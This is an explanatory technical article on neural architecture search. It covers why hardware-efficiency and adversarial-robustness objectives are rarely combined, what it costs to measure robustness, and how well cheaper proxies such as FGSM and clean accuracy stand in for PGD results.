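# Why neural architecture search rarely optimises hardware efficiency and security together

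## Architecture search, hardware cost and adversarial robustness

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of neural networks. A search algorithm chooses how many layers a network has, what each layer computes, how wide the layers are and how they connect, which an engineer would otherwise decide by hand. Ordinary training then sets the network's weights. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to at least the late 1980s, though it drew wide attention only in 2017, when Zoph and Le published a method that used reinforcement learning. Researchers released more than a thousand papers on NAS between 2020 and the survey's publication.

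Most early neural architecture search (NAS) optimised accuracy alone. Hardware-aware NAS also looks for networks that run quickly, or use little energy or memory, on a particular device. Security-aware NAS looks instead for networks that withstand an attacker, who in most published work alters the network's input. *HERCULES*, a survey of efficient and robust search (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), observes that researchers have often studied these goals in isolation. Why have the two lines of work stayed separate, and what would an objective that covers both have to include? Is the trade-off between efficiency and robustness inherent in neural networks, or does it come from how researchers have searched for and trained them?

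### The parts of a search

An earlier survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), divides NAS methods into three parts: a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance.

The search space is the set of networks that the algorithm may choose from. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) defines one small enough to describe completely. Every network in it has the same skeleton: an opening convolution, three stacks of five identical cells with a downsampling block between stacks, and a final classifier. Only the inside of the cell varies. A cell has four nodes, with an edge from each node to every later one, making six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection that leaves its input unchanged, or "zeroize", which removes the edge. Each node sums its inputs. Five choices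 on six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells.

Suppose a cell has 3×3 convolutions on the edges from the first node to the second and from the second to the fourth, a skip connection from the first to the fourth, and zeroize on the other edges. The result is two convolutions in a row with a shortcut around them, much like the residual block in the hand-designed ResNet family. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) points out that some of the 15,625 cells perform the same computation under different labels, because a skip connection from the first node to the second makes those two nodes identical.

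The search strategy determines which candidate to try next. It may be random sampling, reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation or an evolutionary algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of good cells and mutates them, for instance by swapping the operation on one edge. In this space, each cell has 24 neighbours that differ from it by one such swap.

Performance estimation supplies the score that guides the strategy. In the notation of White and colleagues, with $a$ for an architecture, $\mathcal{A}$ for the search space and $w$ for the weights, the basic problem is

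$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

In neural architecture search (NAS), the outer problem is to find the architecture with the lowest error on validation data, and the inner problem is to train that architecture's weights on training data. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) treats this as a leader-and-follower problem, in which the architecture is chosen first and can't be judged until its weights have been trained. This nesting is why NAS takes so much computation. Early searches that trained each sampled candidate separately sometimes took thousands of GPU-days. Dong and Yang trained every cell in their search space for 200 epochs (passes over the training data) on each of three image datasets, and published the results so that others could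 look up an accuracy instead of computing it. The search space of DARTS, a well-known search method, holds about 10¹⁸ networks, which is too many to train this way.

A supernet, one large network that contains every candidate as a part, avoids most of that training. For the four-node cell, each of the six edges would hold all five operations, thirty in total, and each of the 15,625 possible cells would keep one operation per edge. Including a sixth operation would add only six operations to the supernet's cell but raise the number of possible cells to 46,656.

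In one common procedure, each training step picks a candidate at random and updates only the supernet weights that this candidate uses. After training, the search algorithm scores a candidate by measuring its validation accuracy with weights taken from the supernet, without training it separately. The researchers then train the winner from scratch. DARTS instead gives every operation on an edge a numerical importance, runs a mixture of all the operations weighted by importance, and adjusts the importances by gradient descent alongside the network's weights. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest importance on each edge. The three-part division does not fit DARTS well, because its search strategy and performance estimate are hard to separate.

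All this relies on candidates ranking in roughly the same order with shared weights as they would after separate training. White and colleagues list experiments for and against that assumption and consider it hard to predict how far it will hold for a given search space and dataset. A supernet score is a proxy that takes less compute than training each candidate separately and measuring the result.

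### Hardware cost

*A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (Benmeziane, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2021) dates the first hardware-aware searches to 2017. Such a search needs a cost metric. Some metrics, such as the number of parameters or arithmetic operations, depend only on the network. Researchers count arithmetic operations as floating-point operations (FLOPs) or multiply-accumulates (MACs). One MAC is roughly two FLOPs, but some papers write "FLOPs" when they count MACs, so two published figures for the same network can differ by a factor of two. Latency (the time to process one input) and energy also depend on the device. Accelerator designers may also measure silicon area or multiply energy by latency.

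Timing every candidate on the device during a search is slow, so many methods use a lookup table. The researcher measures each operation once at each position in the network, stores the times $t_h(i, o)$ for device $h$, position $i$ and operation $o$, and estimates the latency of a whole network by addition:

$$\hat{\tau}(a, h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_h(i, a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the operation that architecture $a$ has at position $i$. FBNet, a search space for mobile networks, has 22 positions with nine options each. At most 198 measurements therefore cover about 10²¹ networks.

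How accurate the sum is depends on the device. *HW-NAS-Bench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared summed block costs with measurements of the whole network for 100 random FBNet architectures. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. For latency, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.92 on an embedded GPU, a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Pixel 3 phone. On Google's Edge TPU it was 0.36 for networks sized for the CIFAR-100 dataset and 0.58 for ImageNet. Li, Yu and colleagues suspect the Edge TPU's compiler is responsible. That would make sense, since a sum of separate timings cannot capture the effect of a compiler that merges or reorders neighbouring operations.

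Operation counts (FLOPs) are easier to obtain than timings but are often a worse guide to speed. They cover only arithmetic, while a processor also spends time moving data in and out of memory, and chips differ in the operations they handle well. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Hardware-aware Neural Architecture Search*, timed common building blocks with similar FLOPs on three mobile processors. One block took almost the same time on a signal processor with or without a small module that rescales its channels, but on a vision processor the two versions' times differed by a factor of more than 24. Li and colleagues note that NASNet-A, a product of early NAS, has about as many FLOPs as the hand-designed MobileNetV1 but can be slower because its irregular structure is poorly suited to hardware.

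The choice of device therefore changes which network a search selects. *LLMForge* (2026) describes a search for small language models using measurements from an A100 GPU and simulations of three accelerators. The four targets led to visibly different designs. On the A100, where memory bandwidth is plentiful, the search chose the widest attention heads of the four. Where reloading stored keys and values for every new token added substantial overhead, it cut the number of key-value heads and widened the feed-forward layers.

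The simplest hardware-aware objective, which Zhang and colleagues use, is to maximise validation accuracy while latency on the chosen device stays under a limit. Gambella and colleagues give a general form. Let $\text{Acc}(a)$ be clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and let $C_1, \dots, C_N$ be costs:

$$\min_{a} \; G\big(\text{Acc}(a), C_1(a), \dots, C_N(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Acc}(a) > \bar{A}, \;\; C_i(a) < \bar{C}_i.$$

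$G$ stands for whatever method trades the terms off, with its sign set so that lower is better. Accuracy appears both in $G$ and in the floor $\bar{A}$ because minimising $G$ alone might select a very efficient network that is too inaccurate to use.

### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. For an image $x$, the changed image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $p$ sets the norm that measures the size of the change. When $p = \infty$, a common choice, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, a pixel at 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget is part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker knows, what they may change and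 by how much.

An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute which direction of change raises its loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, write it as

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

after which they clip the result to valid pixel values. Each pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction makes the loss grow. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, usually from a random starting point within the budget, and recomputes the gradient each time:

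$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to the nearest point within the budget. PGD is stronger than FGSM because the loss is not linear, so the direction that increases it fastest at the start may stop increasing it halfway.

AutoAttack, the standard test for final evaluation, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest input change that alters the predicted class, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients. An ensemble helps because a network can block one kind of attack, for example by making its gradients uninformative, without being any safer.

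Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a specified attack of a specified strength. It is an upper estimate, since a better attack may find more errors and computing the true worst case is usually intractable. Accuracy under FGSM in particular tends to overstate a network's robustness. Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM for their search partly because they expected stronger attacks to reduce the accuracy of nearly every conventionally trained candidate to almost zero, leaving the search no way to rank them.

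The standard defence is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images, it minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each one:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x', y; w) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is training. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly, so *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) approximates it with seven PGD steps. This is a common method, and it makes each update take several times as much computation.

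### Where the two objectives differ

For robust search, Gambella and colleagues replace the costs with a robustness term $R(a, \rho, \Delta)$, the accuracy under a disturbance of type $\Delta$ and intensity $\rho$. For an adversarial attack, $\rho$ is the budget $\epsilon$.

| | Hardware-aware NAS | Robust NAS |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities traded off | $\text{Acc}, C_1, \dots, C_N$ | $\text{Acc}, R$ |
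| Floor on clean accuracy | $\text{Acc} > \bar{A}$ | $\text{Acc} > \bar{A}$ |
| Limit on cost | $C_i < \bar{C}_i$ | none |
| Floor on robustness | none | $R > \bar{R}$ |

Nothing in this form of robust search rules out a very large, slow network, and nothing in a hardware-aware search rules out a fragile one. There are exceptions, such as Ning and colleagues' search for robust networks at a fixed number of FLOPs. A joint objective needs more than merging the columns, because the term they share, $\text{Acc}$, can have two meanings. When a robust search uses adversarial training, $\text{Acc}$ describes weights fitted to attacked images, whereas in an ordinary hardware-aware search it describes weights fitted to clean ones. The same architecture can score differently in each case.

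The symbol $\Delta$ also covers disturbances not caused by an attacker. Analog memory chips that store weights as electrical conductances drift after programming. Gambella and colleagues cite a case in which drift alone reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.75% to 10%, the level of random guessing, within 1,000 seconds. Tolerance of such faults and noise is called reliability. An adversarial attack alters the input in the worst direction the attacker can find, whereas device noise usually alters the weights at random, so reliability is naturally measured by average accuracy over many random draws. A network may be reliable but vulnerable to attack, or the reverse.

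Security can also mean confidentiality or the absence of backdoors. Confidentiality concerns what an outsider can learn about a model's weights or the private data users submit to it. One way to protect the data is to run the network on encrypted inputs. This restricts the network to polynomial operations, so the search treats the requirement as a limit on the allowed operations rather than as a score. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants, typically through poisoned training data, and that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Robust accuracy under PGD does not measure confidentiality or show whether a model has a backdoor.

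### The Pareto front

When a search has several objectives, often no single network is best on all of them. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Some search methods return the whole front. Others combine the objectives into one score, using weights that fix the trade-off in advance, and return a single network.

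Take three invented candidates:

| Network | Latency | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ms | 90% | 40% |
| B | 20 ms | 94% | 45% |
| C | 25 ms | 92% | 52% |

A hardware-aware search, which compares latency and clean accuracy, keeps A and B but discards C because B is both faster and more accurate. A robust search, which compares clean and robust accuracy, keeps B and C but discards A because B is better on both. A search over all three objectives keeps A, B and C, since A is the fastest, B has the highest clean accuracy and C is the most robust. A team that ran the hardware-aware search first and then tested only the remaining candidates for robustness would never test C.

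## How published surveys and methods divide the two goals

### What earlier surveys cover

Gambella and colleagues compare their survey with 15 earlier surveys of NAS, marking whether each covers efficiency, robustness and continual learning (training a network on a series of tasks without losing its skill at the earlier ones). They judge that five cover efficiency fully and seven partly, while two cover robustness fully and 13 leave it out. Only one covers both efficiency and robustness, a 2024 review by Krestinskaya and colleagues of architecture search for in-memory computing, in which the hardware computes inside its memory arrays.

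Even that overlap probably has little to do with attackers. When Gambella and colleagues discuss in-memory hardware, they use "robustness" to mean tolerance of noisy devices, which is reliability. If Krestinskaya and colleagues use the word the same way, none of the 15 surveys covers both hardware efficiency and adversarial attacks. However, the list is incomplete, as it omits the 2023 survey by White and colleagues.

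### How many methods combine them

Individual methods follow a similar pattern. Gambella and colleagues list 33 hardware-aware searches in three groups: those that compress a network, those that design the network and its accelerator chip together, and those that look for networks that adjust their computation to each input. None of the 33 optimises for robustness. One of them, CNAS, can restrict a network to the polynomial operations that encrypted inference requires, so at least one method listed as hardware-aware also has a use in security.

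The survey covers six searches for adversarial robustness that have no efficiency objective: RobNet, AdvRush, RACL, RNAS, REASON and WsrNAS. Three others, NADAR, ANAS and RoHNAS (2022), combine robustness with efficiency.

That figure of three depends heavily on definitions. Gambella and colleagues describe 11 methods as joint searches for efficiency and robustness to fixed disturbances. Four of the 11 deal with device noise, three with variation in the input data, such as background noise in speech, and one with small changes to the weights. The count of joint methods is 11 if every sense of "robustness" qualifies, three if only robustness to attackers does, and one if the cost must also depend on a real device.

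The three adversarial methods use very different efficiency metrics. NADAR limits FLOPs and ANAS reduces MACs. Only RoHNAS optimises energy, latency and memory on a particular kind of chip. A network with limited operations can still be large. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, the NADAR network has 50.6 million parameters, while the CNAS network has 2.2 million.

The survey's references also omit several methods. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) searches for networks that balance clean accuracy, robust accuracy and FLOPs. Ning and colleagues search for robust networks at a fixed number of FLOPs. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) has no cost term and follows the gradients of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones. Adding these methods gives the following minimum counts.

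| Objectives besides clean accuracy | In the survey | Missing from the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, no cost | 6 (RobNet, AdvRush, RACL, RNAS, REASON, WsrNAS) | 1 (Ou and colleagues) | 7 |
| Robustness and a count of operations | 2 (NADAR, ANAS) | 2 (Ning and colleagues; Mousavi and colleagues) | 4 |
| Robustness and energy, latency or memory on a given device | 1 (*RoHNAS*) | 0 | 1 |

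Three more searches for compact robust networks, E2RNAS, RoCo-NAS and LRNAS, are missing from the survey's references and would probably raise the figure in the middle row. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Sapkota and colleagues, 2024) also combines compression with a search for robust architectures. The figure in the first row is surely too low as well, since the survey omits at least one method that belongs there.

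The corrected counts suggest that researchers who search for robust networks often consider size but rarely the device, while those who search for fast networks almost never consider an attacker. Nearly as many of the robust-network methods include some measure of resource use as leave it out, but only one adversarial method ties that measure to a chip. The survey includes 33 hardware-aware methods without a robustness objective.

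By contrast, the survey has three searches that optimise tolerance of device noise alone and four that combine it with efficiency. One likely explanation is that both quantities come from the same model of the hardware. An attack on an image's pixels needs no model of the chip, but a team that simulates an analog memory array to estimate its noise has already done much of the work needed to estimate its energy use.

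### Two lines of work

The two groups of researchers also test their networks differently. ProxylessNAS (2019) and FBNet (2019) search for networks with high accuracy and low latency. Once-for-All (2020) trains one supernet, then selects parts that meet a limit on latency, energy or operations. According to figures that Gambella and colleagues collected, training the supernet takes about 1,200 GPU-hours and each search then takes about 40. All three papers report results on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. FBNet, for example, reaches 74.1% accuracy on ImageNet and takes 23.1 milliseconds per image on a Samsung S8 phone.

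The robust searches mostly use smaller images and report accuracy under attack instead of performance on a device. Five of the six in the survey give results on CIFAR-10, and only REASON gives results on ImageNet. By contrast, eight of the 15 compression searches report ImageNet results. AdvRush classifies 87.30% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 52.80% after a PGD attack of 100 steps. ProxylessNAS reaches 97.92% on clean CIFAR-10 images but reports no figure for attacked ones. Most of the ten-point difference in clean accuracy probably comes from adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy, so the difference is weak evidence of which search found the better architecture.

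Robust searches are hard to compare even with each other. The survey gives results after 100 PGD steps for RobNet and RACL, after 20 steps for RNAS, and after the weaker one-step FGSM for WsrNAS. Of the six entries for robust searches, only the one for WsrNAS gives the size of the network, 4.5 million parameters, and none gives latency. None of the 33 hardware-aware entries gives robust accuracy, so finding out whether FBNet is vulnerable to attack or AdvRush is slow would require running the experiments.

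Yet the two lines share much of their machinery. AdvRush, RNAS and RACL all extend DARTS, the gradient-based search that also underlies several hardware-aware methods. Each adds a different penalty:

- AdvRush penalises large eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, so that the loss changes smoothly around each input.
- RNAS penalises differences between the network's outputs on natural and adversarial data.
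- RACL penalises an approximation of the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how far the output can move when the input moves by a given amount.

A gradient-based search can also account for latency by adding a term to the loss. According to Gambella and colleagues, RobNet and REASON start from the Once-for-All supernet. RobNet briefly fine-tunes candidates with adversarial training and then attacks them, while REASON uses CLEVER, a robustness score that does not depend on any particular attack. Once-for-All included limits on latency and energy, but neither method includes them in its objectives. The tools for a joint search were therefore available early.

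Publication venues only partly separate the two lines of research. The AAAI conference published both InstaNAS, which optimises accuracy and latency, in 2020 and WsrNAS, a robust search, in 2023. The divide is clearer for hardware-aware NAS that designs a network together with its chip. This work often appears at electronic design conferences such as the Design Automation Conference, where none of the robust searches in the survey were published.

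Two joint methods seem to extend measurements their authors already used, which helps explain their cost metrics. Three of NADAR's four authors had also worked on RACL, a robust search, and NADAR added the simplest available cost metric, a count of FLOPs. Three of RoHNAS's authors had earlier built NASCaps, a hardware-aware search that optimises accuracy, energy, latency and memory. RoHNAS kept those objectives and added robustness.

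### Why researchers kept the goals apart

Researchers who discuss the split often begin with network capacity, or size. Mousavi and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs a large, well-designed network and works less well in lightweight ones. Gambella and colleagues write that robustness "consistently scales with model size". If so, a search for small networks would be unlikely to find robust ones.

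Gambella and colleagues offer thin evidence from two hand-designed networks. WideResNet-28-10 has 36.48 million parameters, 3.27 times as many as ResNet-18's 11.17 million, and its robust accuracy is about 5% higher. The networks also differ in depth and width, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, and a single pair cannot establish a consistent scaling trend.

An experiment by Mousavi and colleagues complicates their own argument. They trained a supernet containing more than 10¹⁹ networks, using the largest to teach the smaller ones. At first they updated randomly chosen networks at each step. Among 2,000 networks sampled from this supernet, even the most accurate fell about 13% short of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in both clean and robust accuracy. They then trained large networks first and introduced smaller ones in three stages. They report that this improved accuracy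 by 13% and robustness by 14% over random sampling. At least some of the smaller networks' weakness therefore came from how the team had trained them. The experiment does not show whether a small network can match a large one when both have the best available training.

Researchers also blame the computation needed to measure robustness. Mousavi and colleagues considered it impractical to evaluate a wide range of candidates during their search, so they measured 2,000 and trained a predictor to estimate the rest. Gambella and colleagues likewise warn against running full attacks inside a search. Their figures give this some support, putting NASCaps at about one GPU-day and *RoHNAS*, which adds robustness to nearly the same objectives, at about 83 GPU-days (2,000 GPU-hours). Other settings may also have differed between the two searches, so robustness may not account for all of the increase.

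But some robust searches need little compute. RACL, which relies on its Lipschitz penalty, needed about half a GPU-day on CIFAR-10, compared with about nine for FBNet on the much larger ImageNet. Limited compute is a good reason to avoid repeated attacks during a search, but a weaker reason to leave robustness out entirely.

Other accounts describe the separation more than they explain it. In *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI* (2021), Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues wrote that researchers had proposed techniques for each challenge individually, at different layers of hardware and software. Their own overview follows the same division, discussing NAS with pruning and quantisation (storing numbers at lower precision) under performance and energy, and covering attacks and defences in a separate section. Gambella and colleagues say that hardware-aware methods assume a static, noise-free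 environment. Both observations are fair, but neither group tests whether these practices caused the split.

Another reason may be that most people treat robustness as a matter of training. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so an engineer can choose a fast architecture first and deal with attacks later. Robustness distillation makes this easier by training a small network to reproduce a large robust network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Ou and colleagues object that the architecture limits what adversarial training can achieve, so they argue for searching. Mousavi and colleagues object on more practical grounds that ordinary distillation produces one small network at a time, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of devices an engineer must support.

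### Are efficiency and robustness allies or rivals?

Gambella and colleagues are inconsistent about how efficiency, robustness and continual learning relate. They call the three goals "mutually reinforcing" in the abstract but "orthogonal" in the introduction, where they note that making a network more efficient does not by itself make it robust. Later they list the extra hardware that robustness demands as a weakness of robust search. If robustness always required a larger network, it would compete with efficiency.

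Gambella and colleagues propose a network that activates its computationally heavy robustness modules only when necessary. Most inputs would then need little computation, and the average could fall even if the full network were large. This might work well for a noticeable disturbance such as darkness or a noisy microphone. It is harder to use against an attacker, because the network has to recognise an attack before it can respond, and adversarial examples are designed to look ordinary. They also note that the confidence scores of a single network are poorly calibrated, which makes decisions to stop computing early unreliable even when nobody is attacking. They report no experiment that tests their full framework against an adversary.

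They also propose a shared benchmark, HERCULES-Bench, to make joint methods comparable. Their sketch includes new classes arriving over time, corrupted images, simulated noise in memory devices, operation counts and energy, but no adversarial attacks. Such a benchmark would encourage searches that optimise efficiency and reliability together, but it would not encourage them to include adversarial robustness.

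### Architecture search in edge security

Attackers can often copy a model from the phones and small devices that need efficient networks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes REOM, a tool that converts compiled phone models back into a form that reveals their gradients. REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models from real applications. PGD attacks using these gradients succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks that could only query the model. An engineer choosing a network for a phone should therefore expect some attackers to know its weights.

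Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work published between 2019 and 2025. They found 260 distinct papers and kept 61, of which 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. (They also give a total of 71, which matches the 61 papers plus the ten earlier surveys they discuss.) They sort the defences by their main technique:

| Defence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Splitting a model so that sensitive parts run in a protected area of the processor | 15 |
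| Controlling who can use the model | 8 |
| Disguising the model's structure or weights | 8 |
| Extending what the protected area can do | 7 |
| Making the protected area more efficient | 6 |

Architecture search is not among them. Six of the 17 attack papers concern adversarial attacks, yet Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence paper that targets such attacks. About two thirds of the defences protect intellectual property, mainly by preventing model theft.

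Their search terms account for part of this result. To enter the defence pool, a paper had to contain a phrase such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML" (machine learning on very small devices), together with a term such as "defence", "obfuscation" or "trusted execution". The query had no term for robustness, adversarial training or architecture search. It can miss papers such as *ProARD*, by Mousavi and colleagues, whose abstract describes robust lightweight networks for edge devices but uses none of the required deployment phrases or defence terms. The absence of adversarial defences from the pool therefore reflects the field's vocabulary more than whether anyone has built them.

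Tsiatsikas and colleagues mention architecture search only as future work, suggesting that hardware-aware NAS could optimise robustness against adversarial attacks alongside hardware efficiency. By then NADAR was about five years old and *RoHNAS* about four. Edge-security reviewers still presented the idea as a future possibility, which is further evidence that the groups read little of each other's work.

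Published work also reports a link between efficiency and security that measuring robust accuracy would not reveal. Some mobile chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros. An attacker who tampers with a model's training can reduce the number of zeros among its internal values, so the chip does more work even on ordinary inputs. One such attack raised battery consumption by 14 to 21% without reducing accuracy. A hardware-aware search that measures energy only on untampered networks could favour a network that depends on this saving, without revealing the risk.

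### Hardware-aware search for language models

Hardware-aware NAS has since expanded to language models, and the survey's examples continue the older pattern. LoNAS attaches small trainable matrices to a frozen language model and uses them to determine which parts of each layer to remove, with accuracy and FLOPs as its objectives. A successor, which Gambella and colleagues call LoNAS-2, can also remove whole layers. Meta's Composer searches over the order and proportion of attention and feed-forward layers, which most language models alternate. It optimises accuracy, latency, training time and the size of the key-value cache, which stores data that lets a model continue a text without reprocessing all of it.

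None of the three has a robustness objective. They report accuracy on tests of language understanding, common sense or mathematics. Robust accuracy as measured on images would not transfer directly, because it assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change the pixels, and that limit does not apply to a rewritten prompt. A security-aware search for language models would first need a threat model suited to text.

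Security researchers have also studied some of the same components. The edge-security review covers several defences for language models on phones and other devices, mostly against theft or leakage. One of them, KV-Shield, protects the key-value cache, from which an eavesdropper could reconstruct a user's conversation. It rearranges the model's weights to scramble the cached data, and restores the original order only inside a protected area of the processor. Composer accounts only for the cache's memory use. The cache's size also affects how much data a defence like KV-Shield must unscramble, so a search that measured latency with the defence switched on might choose a different network.

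## What it costs to score an architecture for speed and for robustness

The most common explanation for the gap is that robustness takes too much computation to measure inside a search. Several teams have published how long each step took, so this explanation can be checked with arithmetic.

### Scoring one candidate

Once a researcher has filled the lookup table, they can score the latency of a candidate from the FBNet search space by adding only 22 numbers. Measuring clean accuracy takes longer because they must train the candidate, or a supernet that contains it, and then run the candidate on the validation images.

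Robust accuracy normally requires adversarial training as well, since a strong attack defeats almost any network trained on clean images alone. With seven-step PGD, each batch needs seven gradient passes to build the attacked images and an eighth to update the weights, while standard training needs only one pass. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, trained networks this way for 50 epochs in batches of 256. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that takes about 78,400 gradient passes per network, against 9,800 for standard training. The ratio can be higher in practice, and Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) report in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* that their adversarial training took more than ten times as long as standard training.

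Attacking the finished network adds little computation. A 20-step PGD attack on 10,000 test images, in batches of the same size, takes about 800 gradient passes, or 1% of the number used in training.

### A thousand candidates

Wu and colleagues adversarially trained every distinct network in the NAS-Bench-201 search space and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. Of the 15,625 cells, 6,466 differ in what they compute. Three datasets and three random seeds made 6,466 × 3 × 3 = 58,194 training runs. One seed on one dataset took about 34 hours on 350 GPUs, so the total was

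$$34 \times 350 \times 9 \approx 107{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or about 12 years on a single GPU. That works out at 1.8 GPU-hours for each run, including the final attacks.

At this rate, a search that trained 1,000 candidates once each would take about 1,840 GPU-hours, or about ten days on eight GPUs. If the factor of eight holds, standard training of the same candidates would take about 230 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on the same machines. A ten-day wait is long but not prohibitive, and 1,840 GPU-hours is of the same order of magnitude as the 1,200 used for the Once-for-All supernet.

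This is a favourable case, however, because the images measure 32×32 pixels or less and training lasts only 50 epochs. Ning and colleagues trained their final networks for 110 epochs, and Valentim and colleagues trained theirs for 200. Feng and colleagues expected ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet to take thousands of GPU-days, so they used a faster method for 30 epochs.

But a good search may need far fewer than 1,000 candidates. Wu and colleagues ran several search algorithms on their table, allowing each 150 lookups and averaging the results over 100 runs. Local search, which repeatedly tests the neighbours of a good cell, found networks that averaged 48.1% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. The network with the best average robustness in the whole space has 48.2%. Without the table, training 150 candidates would take about 276 GPU-hours.

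### Sharing the adversarial training

An adversarially trained supernet spreads the training compute over all candidates. Feng and colleagues built one for the DARTS search space as a point of comparison. Training it took 6.3 GPU-days, and searching it took another 2.2. After separate adversarial training, the chosen network correctly classified 84.34% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 50.79% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack.

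Once the candidates share their training, the attack becomes the most time-consuming part of scoring each one. Ning and colleagues estimate that a seven-step PGD attack takes almost as long as eight clean tests. They seem to count each attack step as one test, but a step also needs a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the true multiple may be above 20. Scoring one candidate across eight supernets of different widths took them about 25 minutes, or roughly three minutes per supernet. At that rate, scoring a thousand candidates in a single supernet would take about 52 GPU-hours, plus the time to train the supernet.

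Shared weights introduce errors that matter for a joint search. A supernet fixes the number of channels but not the size of the candidates, so larger candidates tend to score better. In a supernet with 24 starting channels, one of Ning and colleagues' designs scored 0.594 (the average of its clean and robust accuracy) with 329 million FLOPs, and a second scored 0.572 with 261 million. In the supernet with 64 channels, the second design scored higher, at 0.648 with 1,708 million FLOPs, compared with 0.636 and 2,140 million for the first. A search that used only the 24-channel supernet would have picked the first design, which did worse at the larger size and needed more computation.

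Gradient-based searches can fail more seriously. When Wu and colleagues looked up the cells that two such methods selected, AdvRush's had 33.0% accuracy under PGD and DARTS's had 21.3%, while random search reached 47.0%. Neither AdvRush nor DARTS adversarially trains its supernet, so the result is not direct evidence against adversarially trained supernets, but it shows that a search that uses little compute can do much worse than random choice.

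### One attack step instead of seven

FGSM needs one gradient pass instead of PGD's seven. Ning and colleagues scored 200 random candidates with both attacks, using a supernet trained with seven-step PGD. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Switching to FGSM and halving the number of validation images cut the time for each candidate from 25 minutes to about three.

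They then trained a supernet with FGSM as well, as an earlier robust search had done. The correlation with the original PGD scores fell to 0.085, almost zero, so in this experiment FGSM worked as a shortcut for scoring but not for training. The likely cause is gradient masking. A network trained only against one-step attacks can learn to make that single step harmless, for instance by bending its loss surface sharply around each image, while remaining vulnerable to attacks that take several smaller steps.

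Both correlations compare one supernet score with another. NAS-RobBench-201 allows a better check, because each of its networks has its own weights. Wu and colleagues measured how the PGD accuracy of adversarially trained networks correlates with several scores that take less compute to obtain. They took the scores for standard training from the dataset in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. The figures are for CIFAR-10, and any attacks use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

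| Cheaper score | Training required | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy | Adversarial | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy | Adversarial | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy | Standard | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | Standard | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | Standard | 0.382 |

The third row counts against the argument from cost. Every hardware-aware search already estimates clean accuracy after standard training, and in this space, ranking architectures by that number alone gives nearly the same order as the full procedure. The selected architecture would still need adversarial training to become robust, but the search could find it without running any attacks.

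The space contains many poor networks that do badly on every measure, which raises the correlation. The rankings agree less well among the best networks, where a search has to choose. Even so, when local search in Wu and colleagues' trials used the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks instead of their PGD accuracy, the average robustness of its choices fell only from 48.1% to 47.8%. The trials don't show whether this holds for networks that vary more in depth and width, because NAS-Bench-201 puts every cell in the same skeleton.

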